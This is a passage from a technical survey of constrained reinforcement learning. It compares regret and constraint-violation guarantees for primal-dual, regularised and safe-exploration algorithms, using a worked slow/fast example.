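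With high probability, this optimistic set contains every truly feasible policy in every episode. The benchmark is then always available, so the standard regret analysis for such gradual updates applies. The violation proof is similar to the one for OptCMDP. The chosen policy meets the limit under optimistic costs, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most the estimation error.

Stradi and colleagues bound both measures by a constant times L|X|√(|A|T), up to a logarithmic factor. Their L is the horizon H. Their |X| counts a separate copy of each state for every step, so it is about HS, and the bound translates to

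Õ(H²S√(AT)).

This is the same as OptCMDP's bound when N = S, so adversarial losses do not worsen the rate. The violation here is positive, but the regret is signed. The inequality that earlier turned signed regret into positive regret no longer applies episode by episode, because the best policy in hindsight may do poorly on a particular episode's losses. A learner can then beat it without violating any constraint.

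SV-OPS can also violate the constraint at the start. Its first policy chooses all actions with equal probability, so in the slow/fast example it plays fast half the time and incurs twice the permitted cost. The result settled a question left open by earlier work on adversarial losses. That work required the learner to see the whole loss function after each episode and bounded only signed violation.

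### Why regret cannot grow more slowly in the worst case

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T in every CMDP, because some CMDPs are ordinary reinforcement-learning problems in which this is already impossible. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that for every algorithm there is an unconstrained problem in which its expected regret is at least

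√(H³SAT) / (48√6)

once T is at least HSA, provided that the horizon is long enough for the learner to reach all the states.

In their hard problem, one choice is slightly better than many others, which are all equally good. The learner begins in a waiting state and decides when to leave it. It then moves down a branching tree of states and picks an action at the end of a branch. That action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Rewards start at a fixed step, so waiting does not in itself reduce the total. The chance of reaching the good state is one half for every combination of leaving time, branch and action except one, for which it is higher by a small amount ε.

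There are on the order of HSA combinations, and telling a chance of ½ + ε from one of ½ takes about 1/ε² trials. In T episodes the learner can try each combination only about T/(HSA) times. If ε is about √(HSA/T), that is too few to find the better one reliably. Missing it costs about Hε per episode, because the good state pays for a constant fraction of the H steps. Over T episodes the loss is of order

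T × H × √(HSA/T) = √(H³SAT).

An ordinary MDP becomes a CMDP if every action is given a cost of 0. All policies are then feasible, so the optimal constrained policy is the optimal policy and regret is unchanged. A general CMDP algorithm must handle this case too, so the lower bound for MDPs also applies to it. Signed and positive regret are equal when no policy can break the limit, so the bound applies to both.

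The theorem rules out a better guarantee that covers all environments at a given T. Because the hard problem changes with T, with ε shrinking as T grows, the theorem does not imply that regret in a fixed environment must keep growing like √T.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, OptCMDP's upper bound is √(NH) times this lower bound. The comparison also confirms that A belongs in the upper bound. Each action in the hard problem leads to at most two states, so N is 2, and without A the upper bound would be smaller than the lower bound when there are enough actions relative to H.

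Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, trace the gap to the step that multiplies the total error in the transition probabilities by H, the largest reward that could remain. Sharper proofs for unconstrained problems avoid this step, but they rely on properties that can fail under a constraint. One proof assumes that the optimal policy is also optimal from every later state, which may not hold when expected cost is limited. Another works backwards from the last step, so that the estimated value of later steps does not depend on the transition data for earlier ones. That independence is lost when a cost limit covers the whole episode, because the limit links all the steps.

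Liu, Li and Yang recover the backward calculation by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, as in the Lagrangian, and restricting the multiplier to a finite grid. They also update the estimated transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some entry has doubled. The resulting regret is Õ(√(SAH³T)), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. The dependence on S and H is better, but the guarantees cover only signed regret and signed violation. After Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes, where ε is now the desired accuracy, the algorithm returns a policy whose reward is within ε of optimal and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. An unconstrained learner needs as many episodes in the worst case.

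This argument gives no lower bound on violation, because every cost in the CMDP built from the hard problem is 0, so violation is 0 whatever the learner does. The √T in OptCMDP's violation bound comes from the way the algorithm explores. The lower bound on regret doesn't rule out another algorithm that violates the constraints far less, or never, while its regret still grows like √T. Stradi and colleagues do prove that keeping violation below order √T increases regret, and that the increase is larger when the Slater margin is smaller.

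## Lagrangian methods, oscillation and cancelled violations

OptCMDP keeps both positive totals near √T, but it has to solve a linear program with up to S²AH unknowns before every episode. Lagrangian methods avoid this by subtracting a penalty for cost, weighted by a multiplier λ, from the reward. They update both the policy and λ after each episode. Most of the computation goes into evaluating the current policy, so the approach also suits neural network policies. Müller and colleagues note that most modern deep-learning algorithms for CMDPs take this form. For the basic version, however, the theory bounds only the signed totals, and the policies can break the limit repeatedly.

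### Updating a policy and a price

The policy is the "primal" variable and the multiplier the "dual" variable, so these algorithms are called primal-dual methods. With a step size η, the standard updates are

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) × exp(η Qₜ(s, a)),

λₜ₊₁ = [λₜ + η(C(πₜ) − α)]⁺.

Qₜ(s, a) is the expected total of reward minus λₜ times cost if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows πₜ to the end of the episode. The policy update makes actions with higher Qₜ more likely. λₜ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. In an unknown environment, the learner uses optimistic estimates in place of the true values. The dual method is a simpler variant that plays the best policy for the current λₜ instead of changing the policy gradually.

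Suppose the learner already knows the rewards and costs in slow/fast, so there is no estimation error. With η = 1 and an initial Lagrange multiplier of 0, the dual method proceeds as follows.

| Episode | Price λ | Fast, after the charge | Slow, after the charge | Policy played | Expected cost minus limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Always fast | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Always fast | +0.75 |
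| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | Always slow | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.2 | Always slow | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Always slow | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Always fast | +0.75 |

Episode 6 starts with the same Lagrange multiplier as episode 2, so episodes 2 to 5 repeat forever. The algorithm therefore behaves like the one-in-four learner, with a positive violation of 0.1875 per episode.

The gradual primal-dual update can play any mixture of slow and fast, but it also oscillates. For a very small η, the probability of fast settles into a cycle between about 3% and 64%, while the multiplier moves between 0 and 1.6. The multiplier rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit, so when the probability of fast has fallen back to the correct 25%, the multiplier is at its peak, twice its correct value of 0.8. It then pushes the probability far below 25%. Likewise, when the multiplier passes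 through 0.8, the probability of fast is at its highest or lowest.

A cycle takes about 16/η episodes, and the policy exceeds the limit in 40% of them. With η = 0.01, that is about 650 unsafe episodes in a row. The average positive violation is about 0.1 per episode for any small step size η, because reducing η slows the swings without narrowing them. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of oscillation in a standard primal-dual method on a two-action problem, again with a known environment.

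*ReLOAD* (2023) gives an informal argument that extreme constraints rarely cause oscillation. If the threshold is 0, for instance, no policy can have any slack, so the Lagrange multiplier never falls and the cost eventually dominates the policy's choices. Oscillation needs an intermediate threshold, where reward and cost conflict and neither dominates.

### Why the average converges

The price is a running record of signed violation. Each episode adds at least η(C(πₜ) − α) to it, so if λ starts at 0,

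signed violation after T episodes ≤ λₜ₊₁ / η, with t = T.

The multiplier λ cannot grow without limit, because a large λ drives the policy towards low constraint cost, and the Slater margin ρ guarantees that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack. If λ stays below a constant and η is of order 1/√T, signed violation is of order √T.

Signed regret follows from a similar calculation. Since C(πₜ) − α is never larger than H in size, λ² grows by at most 2ηλₜ(C(πₜ) − α) + η²H² per episode. Adding up over the run and using the fact that λ² cannot be negative gives

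−Σₜ λₜ(C(πₜ) − α) ≤ ηH²T/2,

which is also of order √T. The policy updates, for their part, earn nearly as much at the changing prices as π* would, again up to a term of order √T. π* is feasible, so the Lagrangian never puts its value below R(π*). Together these facts limit signed regret to order √T. Efroni and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for both a primal-dual and a dual algorithm in an unknown CMDP.

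Neither argument rules out the individual terms oscillating. The mixture policy converges; it picks one of the T past policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. This extends the earlier coin toss between two policies to T policies, and *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) likewise warns against averaging their action probabilities instead.

The mixture policy is awkward to deploy. Lu and colleagues point out that the learner must store every policy it has played, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random draw. In the one-in-four example, someone who draws a single policy and keeps using it has a 25% chance of getting "always fast". Someone who deploys the latest policy gets whichever one the algorithm happened to be playing when it stopped.

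### Tightening the threshold

A learner that aims slightly below the limit can reduce its signed violation from order √T to a constant. Liu and colleagues do this in OptPess-PrimalDual, the algorithm behind their "bounded" violation result. In episode t it acts as if the threshold were α − εₜ, with

εₜ ≈ 5H²√(S³A) × √(log(t/δ′) / t),

where δ′ is the failure probability divided by a polynomial in S, A and H. The price then rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds α − εₜ. The cost estimates themselves remain optimistic, so εₜ is the only source of caution.

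Signed violation is at most the sum of the estimation errors, plus the final Lagrange multiplier, minus the sum of the margins εₜ. The estimation errors add up to at most about 8H²√(S³AT log(T/δ′)), and the margins to about 10H²√(S³AT log(T/δ′)). The difference is large enough to offset the final multiplier as well. This argument covers all but the early episodes, in which εₜ is still more than half the slack of a safe policy and the tightened problem may have no solution. The number of these episodes does not depend on T, and is of order H⁴S³A/ρ² up to logarithms if the known slack equals ρ. The learner needs to know the expected cost of a safe policy, but not the policy itself.

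The margin reduces reward too. Meeting a limit tightened by εₜ costs at most Hεₜ/ρ per episode, so the regret bound becomes Õ(H³√(S³AT)/ρ).

Wei and colleagues apply the same idea in Triple-Q, which never estimates transition probabilities. It keeps a table of expected future reward, a table of expected future performance on the constraint, and a "virtual queue" that acts as the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm divides the run into frames of T^0.6 episodes and updates the queue once per frame, so the two tables can adapt while the multiplier is fixed. With a margin of order T^(−0.2), its signed regret is Õ(H⁴√(SA) T^0.8/ρ), and its signed violation is at most 0 once T is large enough.

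The requirement on T comes mostly from the margin. Triple-Q's proof requires the margin to be at most ρ/2, but the margin shrinks only as T^(−0.2), so T must exceed a quantity proportional to (√(SAH⁶)/ρ)⁵, up to logarithmic factors. For slow/fast, this is more than 10⁴⁰ episodes. A second condition, T ≥ e^(1/ρ), doesn't raise that number but becomes severe when the Slater margin ρ is very small.

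Neither algorithm controls positive violation. If the dual method in the table above targets a cost of 0.2 instead of 0.25, each fast episode raises the multiplier by 0.8 and each slow one lowers it by 0.2, so the learner plays fast in one episode out of five. Its signed violation falls by 0.05 per episode on average, but each fast episode still exceeds the real limit by 0.75, so positive violation grows by an average of 0.15 per episode. As the margin shrinks, this rate rises back towards 0.1875. OptPess-PrimalDual also plays a deterministic policy in every episode, so in slow/fast it can only alternate between the two. Triple-Q also acts deterministically, and with T = 10,000 its multiplier stays fixed for about 250 episodes at a time.

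### Damping the swings

To stop the oscillation, Müller and colleagues change the Lagrangian itself. They add a small reward for randomness in the policy, measured by its entropy, and a small penalty on large prices, both with weight τ. In the notation used here, the policy update then treats −τ log πₜ(a | s) as extra reward, and the price update becomes

λₜ₊₁ = (1 − ητ)λₜ + η(C(πₜ) − α),

cut off at 0 and at a maximum λ_max. The method comes from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), which analysed it for a known environment with one constraint.

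Without these terms, every mixture of slow and fast is equally good at the correct multiplier, λ = 0.8, so the multiplier alone cannot keep the policy fixed. The entropy term makes the best policy unique for each multiplier, and the shrinkage factor 1 − ητ damps the swings. In slow/fast with η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the swings shrink to about a third of their size every 1,000 episodes. However, the policy settles slightly over the limit, because the multiplier stops changing only when the excess equals τλ. With τ = 0.1, the learner then plays fast with probability 0.337. Reducing τ to 0.01 lowers this probability to 0.258, but the damping takes ten times as long.

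This conflict between bias and speed explains the slow rate that Müller and colleagues prove. With several constraints, their bound on the excess in each episode contains one term proportional to τλ_max and another proportional to 1/λ_max. They set τ = T^(−1/7) and let λ_max grow as T^(1/14), so both terms are of order T^(−1/14). Summing over T episodes gives a bound of order T^(13/14), or about T^0.93, on both positive regret and positive violation. This was the first sublinear bound on both for an efficient primal-dual method in an unknown CMDP. Müller and colleagues list two earlier methods that avoided cancellation, a dual method that lacks the desired computational efficiency and a primal-dual method that runs in exponential time.

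They also tested the effect in simulation, on a randomly generated CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and one constraint. They made the constraint conflict with the reward because a random constraint would be easy to satisfy and cause no oscillation. Over about 4,000 episodes, the unregularised algorithm kept alternating between violating the constraint and satisfying it by more than necessary, while the regularised one settled.

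The unregularised algorithm looked better than the regularised one when negative values could cancel positive ones in the totals, but worse when only positive values were counted. Its signed regret could even be negative. Changing the learning rate affected how often the unregularised policies oscillated, but not how far they swung.

The simulation is stronger evidence of the failure than of the theorem. Müller and colleagues ran each algorithm with six parameter settings and reported the best, because the settings from their proof would have needed many more episodes to show any benefit. The curves also average only five runs.

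### When the latest policy converges

Sublinear total positive violation does not imply that the policies converge. A learner could play "always fast" in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the optimal constrained policy in all the others. Its positive violation would total about 0.75√T, but it would keep returning to "always fast" indefinitely.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) rules this out with a stronger guarantee. With high probability, the number of episodes in which its algorithm, UOpt-RPGPD, has an error above ε is at most of order ε^(−7), simultaneously for every ε > 0, where error covers both lost reward and excess cost. Errors above any fixed size then occur in only finitely many episodes, so the policies converge to the optimum.

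The same statement also bounds the positive totals. If at most Kε^(−7) episodes have an error above ε, for some constant K, then the n-th largest error is at most (K/n)^(1/7), so the sum over T episodes is at most of order T^(6/7). UOpt-RPGPD achieves this by lowering both the step size and τ as learning proceeds, whereas Müller and colleagues fix them in advance for a given T.

This difference explains why later papers disagree about whether the algorithm of Müller and colleagues has last-iterate convergence. In their tables, Kitamura and colleagues list it as lacking this property, while Zuo and colleagues list it as having it. With τ fixed, a single run settles near a slightly wrong policy, as in slow/fast. The final policy gets arbitrarily close to optimal only if the user restarts with a larger T and new settings.

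Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, found that much of the slowness came from the growing λ_max. If λ_max is instead a large enough constant, the best regularised price lies strictly below it, and the excess on each constraint is exactly τ times its price, as in slow/fast. The learner can therefore use a τ proportional to the desired accuracy ε, whereas Müller and colleagues needed ε². This cuts the number of episodes needed for a final policy within ε of optimal from order ε^(−14) to order ε^(−6). Tran and colleagues also extend the result to environments with too many states to list, if known features describe them well enough. Their guarantee covers the final policy but not the total regret and violation during learning.

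### A price without memory

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm, CPD-PO, that achieves Õ(√T) for both the sum of positive regret and the sum of positive violation without regularisation. Its Lagrange multiplier is 0 if the current policy meets the limit under optimistic cost estimates, and (H + 1)/ρ if it does not. CPD-PO can cope with the jumps between these two values because it updates the policy gradually, using a method designed for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes.

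In slow/fast the high multiplier is 2/0.25 = 8. If the learner knows the costs, the probability of fast climbs slowly to 0.25. The first step past 0.25 triggers the high multiplier, which pushes the probability down nine times as fast as it climbed. The multiplier returns to 0 as soon as the policy is feasible again, whereas an accumulated multiplier would keep pushing the probability down. The policy therefore stays in a narrow band around the optimum, and the band shrinks with the step size.

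The proof, leaving out estimation error and taking a single constraint, rests on one quantity:

Gₜ = R(π*) − R(πₜ) + ((H + 1)/ρ) × [C(πₜ) − α]⁺.

A policy can out-earn π* by at most H/ρ for each unit of excess cost, so Gₜ is at least [C(πₜ) − α]⁺/ρ and never negative. It is also at least R(π*) − R(πₜ). The sum of Gₜ over all episodes therefore bounds positive regret, and ρ times that sum bounds positive violation. The gradual policy updates keep the sum to order √T/ρ. With m constraints, the full bounds translate to

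positive regret: Õ(mH⁴S√(AT)/ρ), positive violation: Õ(mH⁴S√(AT)).

The Slater margin ρ cancels out of the violation bound. Pandit and colleagues find the same pattern in their bandit problem, where they cap the Lagrange multiplier at 2/ρ, the value of (H + 1)/ρ for H = 1. Both methods require ρ, or at least a lower bound on it, to set the multiplier. CPD-PO's theorems bound total regret and violation but do not show that the latest policy converges.

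*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* changes the Lagrange multiplier's update in another way to control positive violation. The update adds up only the positive estimated violations, so slack in one episode no longer cancels an excess in another.

### FlexDOME's shrinking margin

Zuo and colleagues combine regularisation with a tightened threshold in an algorithm called FlexDOME. They prove that its positive violation is Õ(1), meaning that it grows at most logarithmically with T, and its positive regret is Õ(T^(5/6)). FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error in every late episode separately, not just the total error over the run as in OptPess-PrimalDual. It can do this only because regularisation has damped the oscillations.

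For each episode after an initial period, the proof gives

excess cost ≤ [eₜ + (4H/ρ)τₜ − εₜ]⁺,

lost reward ≤ eₜ + H log(A) τₜ + (H/ρ)εₜ.

Here εₜ is the margin, τₜ is the regularisation weight, and eₜ reflects how far the current policy and Lagrange multiplier are from the solution of the regularised, tightened problem. A larger margin lowers the first bound and raises the second. The slowest-shrinking part of eₜ comes from estimating the environment and shrinks like t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. Zuo and colleagues let τₜ and εₜ shrink at the same rate and make εₜ large enough to outweigh the other terms. The constraint violations then add up to nearly a constant, while the lost reward sums to order T^(5/6).

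The nearly constant bound holds only after the margin has fallen to half the Slater margin, because until then the tightened problem may have no solution. The proof allows a violation of up to H in each of these early episodes. The theorem's margin is

εₜ = 3.6 × √(H³B) × t^(−1/6) × (log(4SAHt/δ))^(1/4),

where B is a constant that depends on S, A, H and m. Even with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin in slow/fast after 10,000 episodes is about 1.5, six times the whole cost limit. It falls to ρ/2 = 0.125 only after roughly 10¹¹ episodes. Before that, the theorem is compatible with a violation in every episode.

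Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. They multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it is too conservative. With this setting, FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero, while UOpt-RPGPD and the unregularised method kept accumulating violation. When the threshold was fixed, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing regularisation brought the oscillations back. The results support the design, but they do not test the margin for which the theorem holds.

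A second theorem shows that, with η, τ and the margin chosen for a target accuracy ε, the latest policy is within order ε of the optimal reward and has no excess cost after about ε^(−4) log(1/ε) episodes. This is roughly how long the regularised updates take to converge. Under the main theorem's schedule, which accounts for estimation error, the bound on lost reward falls like t^(−1/6), so it takes about ε^(−6) episodes to reach ε, the same order as in the result of Tran and colleagues.

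| Algorithm | Totals bounded | Regret | Violation | Does the latest policy converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic primal-dual (Efroni and colleagues) | Signed | √T | √T | No, it can oscillate |
| Triple-Q (Wei and colleagues) | Signed | T^0.8 | At most 0 for large T | Not shown |
| OptPess-PrimalDual (Liu and colleagues) | Signed | √T | Constant | Not shown; in slow/fast it can only alternate |
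| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | Positive | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | Close to optimal, for settings chosen in advance |
| UOpt-RPGPD (Kitamura and colleagues) | Positive | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | Yes, within a single run |
| CPD-PO (Stradi and colleagues) | Positive | √T | √T | Not shown |
| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | Positive | T^(5/6) | Nearly constant, after a long initial period | Close to optimal and feasible, for settings chosen in advance |

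The table omits logarithms and all factors other than T. Among the methods that bound positive totals, CPD-PO has the lowest regret rate and FlexDOME has the lowest violation rate. Zuo and colleagues report that changing how fast FlexDOME's parameters shrink would not be enough to reduce its regret to √T.

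## Satisfying the constraint in every episode

OptCMDP and the Lagrangian methods can all break the limit, at least early in a run. The strictest guarantee in the CMDP model rules this out. Stradi and colleagues call an algorithm safe if every policy it plays, from the first episode to the last, meets the expected-cost limit:

Cᵢ(πₜ) ≤ αᵢ for every constraint i and every episode t.

The theorems guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode of the run satisfies the constraint. If δ is 0.05 and 100 learners run independently, on average at most five will ever play a policy that exceeds the limit.

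### Why the learner must start with a safe policy that has slack

Suppose a learner in slow/fast knows that one action has cost 0 and the other has cost 1, but not which is which. If fast has cost 1, the learner must play it with probability at most 0.25. If slow has cost 1, the learner must play fast with probability at least 0.75. No policy satisfies both conditions, so the learner's first policy breaks the limit in at least one of the two environments. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) gives this reason for assuming a known safe starting point, and describes the assumption as standard in safe optimisation.

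Knowing a safe policy does not guarantee sublinear regret if that policy uses up the whole limit. Suppose the learner knows that slow costs exactly 0.25, which is the limit, and that fast costs either always 0 or always 1. If fast costs 1, playing it with probability p has an expected cost of 0.25 + 0.75p, which exceeds the limit for any positive p. A safe learner must therefore be sure that fast is free before giving it any probability, but until it plays fast, its data look the same in both environments. If, with probability 1 − δ, it plays slow in every episode when fast costs 1, it must do the same when fast is free. It then loses 0.8 of reward in every episode, so its regret is linear.

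Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, study problems in which an agent's decisions alternate with chance events. They prove that any algorithm that meets the limit in every round with high probability has linear regret in general. Stradi and colleagues note that this result already applies to bandits, which are CMDPs with one state and one step. In the slides for their paper, Bernasconi and colleagues state that, as in the example above, sublinear regret is impossible if the known feasible strategy lies exactly on the limit and possible if it has slack.

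Müller and colleagues write that safety in every episode is impossible "by design", and attribute this to the CMDP model with exploration, not to their algorithm. This is right for a learner like theirs, which starts without a safe policy, but it does not hold for a learner given a baseline policy with a known margin d.

In some other models, knowing some safe actions at the start doesn't help much. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study a learner that has such a set and whose every action must be safe. They prove that average regret cannot go to zero if keeping to the known safe actions gives up a lot of reward and reveals little about the others. A limit on expected cost is less restrictive, because the learner can try a policy that may be unsafe with a small probability.

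### How S-OPS mixes exploration with the baseline

If the baseline costs 0 and the limit is 0.25, the learner can play any policy a quarter of the time, because even if that policy costs 1, the expected cost is 0.25. Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), by Stradi and colleagues, applies this idea in every episode and explores with higher probability as the data improve.

The algorithm receives the baseline policy and a value b for its expected cost, so d = α − b. With several constraints, d is the smallest of these differences. Each episode has four steps.

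1. S-OPS chooses an optimistic policy in the same way as SV-OPS, using the lowest plausible costs. This policy may break the limit.
2. It computes a pessimistic bound w on the optimistic policy's expected cost. For each state-action pair it multiplies the highest plausible cost by the highest plausible probability of a visit, and adds up the results. No single environment may allow all these worst cases at once, so the sum can exceed H, in which case S-OPS sets w to H.
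3. If w is at most α, it plays the optimistic policy. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin and plays the baseline with probability

   μ = (w − α) / (w − b).

4. It follows the selected policy for the whole episode and updates its estimates.

The formula for μ comes from setting the pessimistic cost of the mixture equal to the limit:

μb + (1 − μ)w = α.

If the confidence intervals hold, the optimistic policy's true cost is at most w, so the mixture's cost is at most α. With several constraints, S-OPS calculates μ for each one whose limit w exceeds and uses the largest value.

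In slow/fast, if the baseline is slow, with b = 0, and the optimistic policy is "always fast", with w = 1, then μ = (1 − 0.25)/(1 − 0) = 0.75. The expected cost is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which equals the limit. The coin toss counts as part of the policy, so an episode in which it selects fast is not a violation in this sense.

Some exploration always continues. The probability of playing the optimistic policy is

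1 − μ = (α − b) / (w − b),

and since w is never more than H, this is at least d/H. The learner can therefore collect data about a policy long before it can show that the policy is safe. Exploration begins in the first episode, when S-OPS sets w = H and mixes the baseline with a policy that picks actions uniformly. In slow/fast it then plays fast with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, for an expected cost of half the limit. SV-OPS, without a baseline, starts at twice the limit.

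### What caution costs while the learner finds out

In the original slow/fast example, the pessimistic guess that fast has a cost of 1 is correct, so caution adds very little regret. It adds more when the true cost is lower than the guess. If fast has an average cost of only 0.2, the best policy is to play it always, and "always slow" has a regret of 8,000 after 10,000 episodes.

To isolate the effect of the coin toss, suppose the learner knows the rewards of both actions and the cost of slow, and always proposes "always fast" as its optimistic policy. Let fast's observed average cost be exactly 0.2, with a confidence interval of half-width √(30.8/n) after n plays, as in the OptCMDP example.

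| Plays of fast so far | Episodes so far (approximate) | Pessimistic cost of fast | Next probability of fast |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 370 | 0.755 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 | 2,050 | 0.375 | 0.666 |
| 7,790 | 10,000 | 0.263 | 0.951 |

The true expected cost never exceeds 0.2, so the learner stays within the limit. It plays slow about 2,200 times and has a regret of about 1,770. It would need about 12,300 plays of fast to drop the baseline altogether, because the interval has to shrink to 0.05, the gap between fast's average cost and the limit.

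A smaller known margin slows this down. If the learner knows only that the cost of slow is at most 0.2, then d is 0.05, and the probability of fast starts at 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. Regret after 10,000 episodes rises to about 6,100, although the environment is the same and the actual cost of slow is still zero.

The general regret bound follows from the mixing rule. Rearranging it gives μ(α − b) = (1 − μ)(w − α), and since α − b is at least d,

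μ ≤ (1 − μ)(w − α) / d.

The optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is at most α and the pessimistic one is w, so w − α is no larger than the learner's uncertainty about that cost. The learner plays the policy, and so reduces this uncertainty, with probability 1 − μ. The counting argument used for OptCMDP therefore bounds the sum of (1 − μ)(w − α) over the run by Õ(H²S√(AT)), apart from terms that barely grow with T. Playing the baseline loses at most H per episode, so the total loss from doing so is at most H/d times this sum.

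Zuo and Stradi use this argument to prove that the regret of S-OPS is

Õ(H³S√(AT)/d + H⁴S³A/d).

Stradi and colleagues originally proved a bound of Õ(H⁴S√(AT)/min{d, d²}). They summed the uncertainty without the factor 1 − μ, then allowed for the learner playing the optimistic policy with probability only d/H in every episode. The new proof keeps the same algorithm but improves the leading term by a factor of 10H when d = 0.1.

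### OptPess-LP and its successors

S-OPS allows an adversary to choose the losses. If rewards come from a fixed distribution, the learner can instead plan directly among policies it can already certify as safe. OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, does this with a linear program. It raises each cost estimate by (1 + HS) times a confidence width of √(Z/n), where Z = log(16S²AHT/δ), and keeps only policies that meet the limit at these raised costs. It then plays the remaining policy with the highest optimistic reward.

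At first every policy might fail this test, even the baseline, because the learner has no data yet. OptPess-LP therefore plays only the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below (α + b)/2, halfway between its declared cost and the limit. Liu and colleagues show that this phase lasts at most Õ(H⁴S³A/min{d, d²}) episodes.

In slow/fast with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Z is about 15.7 and the pessimistic cost of slow is 2√(15.7/n), which takes about 4,000 episodes to fall below 0.125. The learner then plays fast for the first time, but with a probability of only about 1.6%, because the pessimistic cost of an untried action is nearly 8, even though no action can cost more than 1. S-OPS avoids this wait because it relies on the declared cost b from the start. It also never treats a policy as costing more than H.

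Pessimism about costs creates a difficulty for the regret proof. OptCMDP's proof works because the optimal constrained policy π* always looks feasible, whereas OptPess-LP may exclude π* for a long time. Liu and colleagues consider a mixture of π* and the baseline that is just cautious enough to pass the test. This mixture earns less than π*, so they add a large bonus to the estimated reward of poorly explored actions, enough to make the mixture look at least as good as π* really is. The coin toss of S-OPS thus appears here too, but only in the proof. The bonus contains a factor of 1/d, because a smaller margin means that the mixture contains more of the baseline. The resulting regret is

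Õ(H³√(S³AT)/d + H⁵S³A/min{d, d²}).

Later algorithms kept zero violation and improved the dependence on the size of the problem. According to Zuo and Stradi, DOPE, by Bura and colleagues (2022), improved the dependence on the number of states, and DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues (2025), improved the dependence on the episode length. With one constraint, the regret of DOPE+ is

Õ(H^2.5 S√(AT)/d + H⁵S³A/d²).

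For 100 states and 20 steps, its leading term is about 45 times smaller than OptPess-LP's. All three algorithms still have the factor 1/d in their leading terms. MA-OPS, which Zuo and Stradi propose, replaces this factor with 1/ρ by using the given baseline to search safely for a better one.

### Finding a safe policy by trial

A learner without a baseline can search for one if it is allowed to break the limit during the search. Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search (CV-OPS), also by Stradi and colleagues, assumes only that some strictly safe policy exists. It ignores reward at first and runs two learners against each other. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while the other shifts the weights towards whichever constraint the policies satisfy least well, so the policies have to improve on all the constraints together.

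The search ends when the total observed slack clearly exceeds what chance and the two learners' regret could produce. A good policy accumulates about ρ of slack per episode, while the stopping threshold grows only like √(t ln t) after t episodes, so the slack eventually exceeds it. CV-OPS then builds a baseline that randomly picks one of the policies played during the search. It estimates the baseline's margin by subtracting an allowance for chance from the average slack. With high probability, this estimate is between ρ/2 and the baseline's true margin. CV-OPS passes the baseline and the estimate to S-OPS, which keeps every later policy within the limit.

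The length of the search doesn't depend on T, so positive violation is bounded by a constant. Stradi and colleagues bound the number of search episodes by

(1/ρ⁴) × (3C₁ + 10H ln(1/δ) + 3C₂ + H)⁴,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants from the regret bounds of the two learners. Positive violation is at most of the order of H times this number, as if every search episode broke the limit by the largest possible amount.

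The fourth power comes from the logarithm in the stopping threshold. Since ln t is at most √t, the threshold is at most Ct^(3/4) for some constant C, and the slack ρt exceeds this bound once t is greater than (C/ρ)⁴. Stradi and colleagues note that a policy learner whose regret bound lacked the logarithm would reduce the dependence to 1/ρ².

A constant bound can still be very large. In slow/fast, with δ = 0.05 and C₁ and C₂ set to 0, the bound on the search is about 235 million episodes, while the version with squares would give about 15,000. The search can be much shorter than the bound, but the stopping rule requires a lot of evidence. Even a learner that happened to play slow from the start would need about 6,100 episodes to satisfy it. That learner would not break the limit, but it would lose 0.2 of reward in each of those episodes.

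| Algorithm | Known at the start | Rewards or losses | Leading term of regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Baseline with margin d | Fixed distribution | H³√(S³AT)/d | 0 |
| DOPE+ | Baseline with margin d | Fixed distribution | H^2.5 S√(AT)/d | 0 |
| S-OPS (newer proof) | Baseline with margin d | Adversarial | H³S√(AT)/d | 0 |
| CV-OPS | A strictly safe policy exists | Adversarial | H⁴S√(AT)/min{ρ, ρ²} | Constant, of order 1/ρ⁴ |

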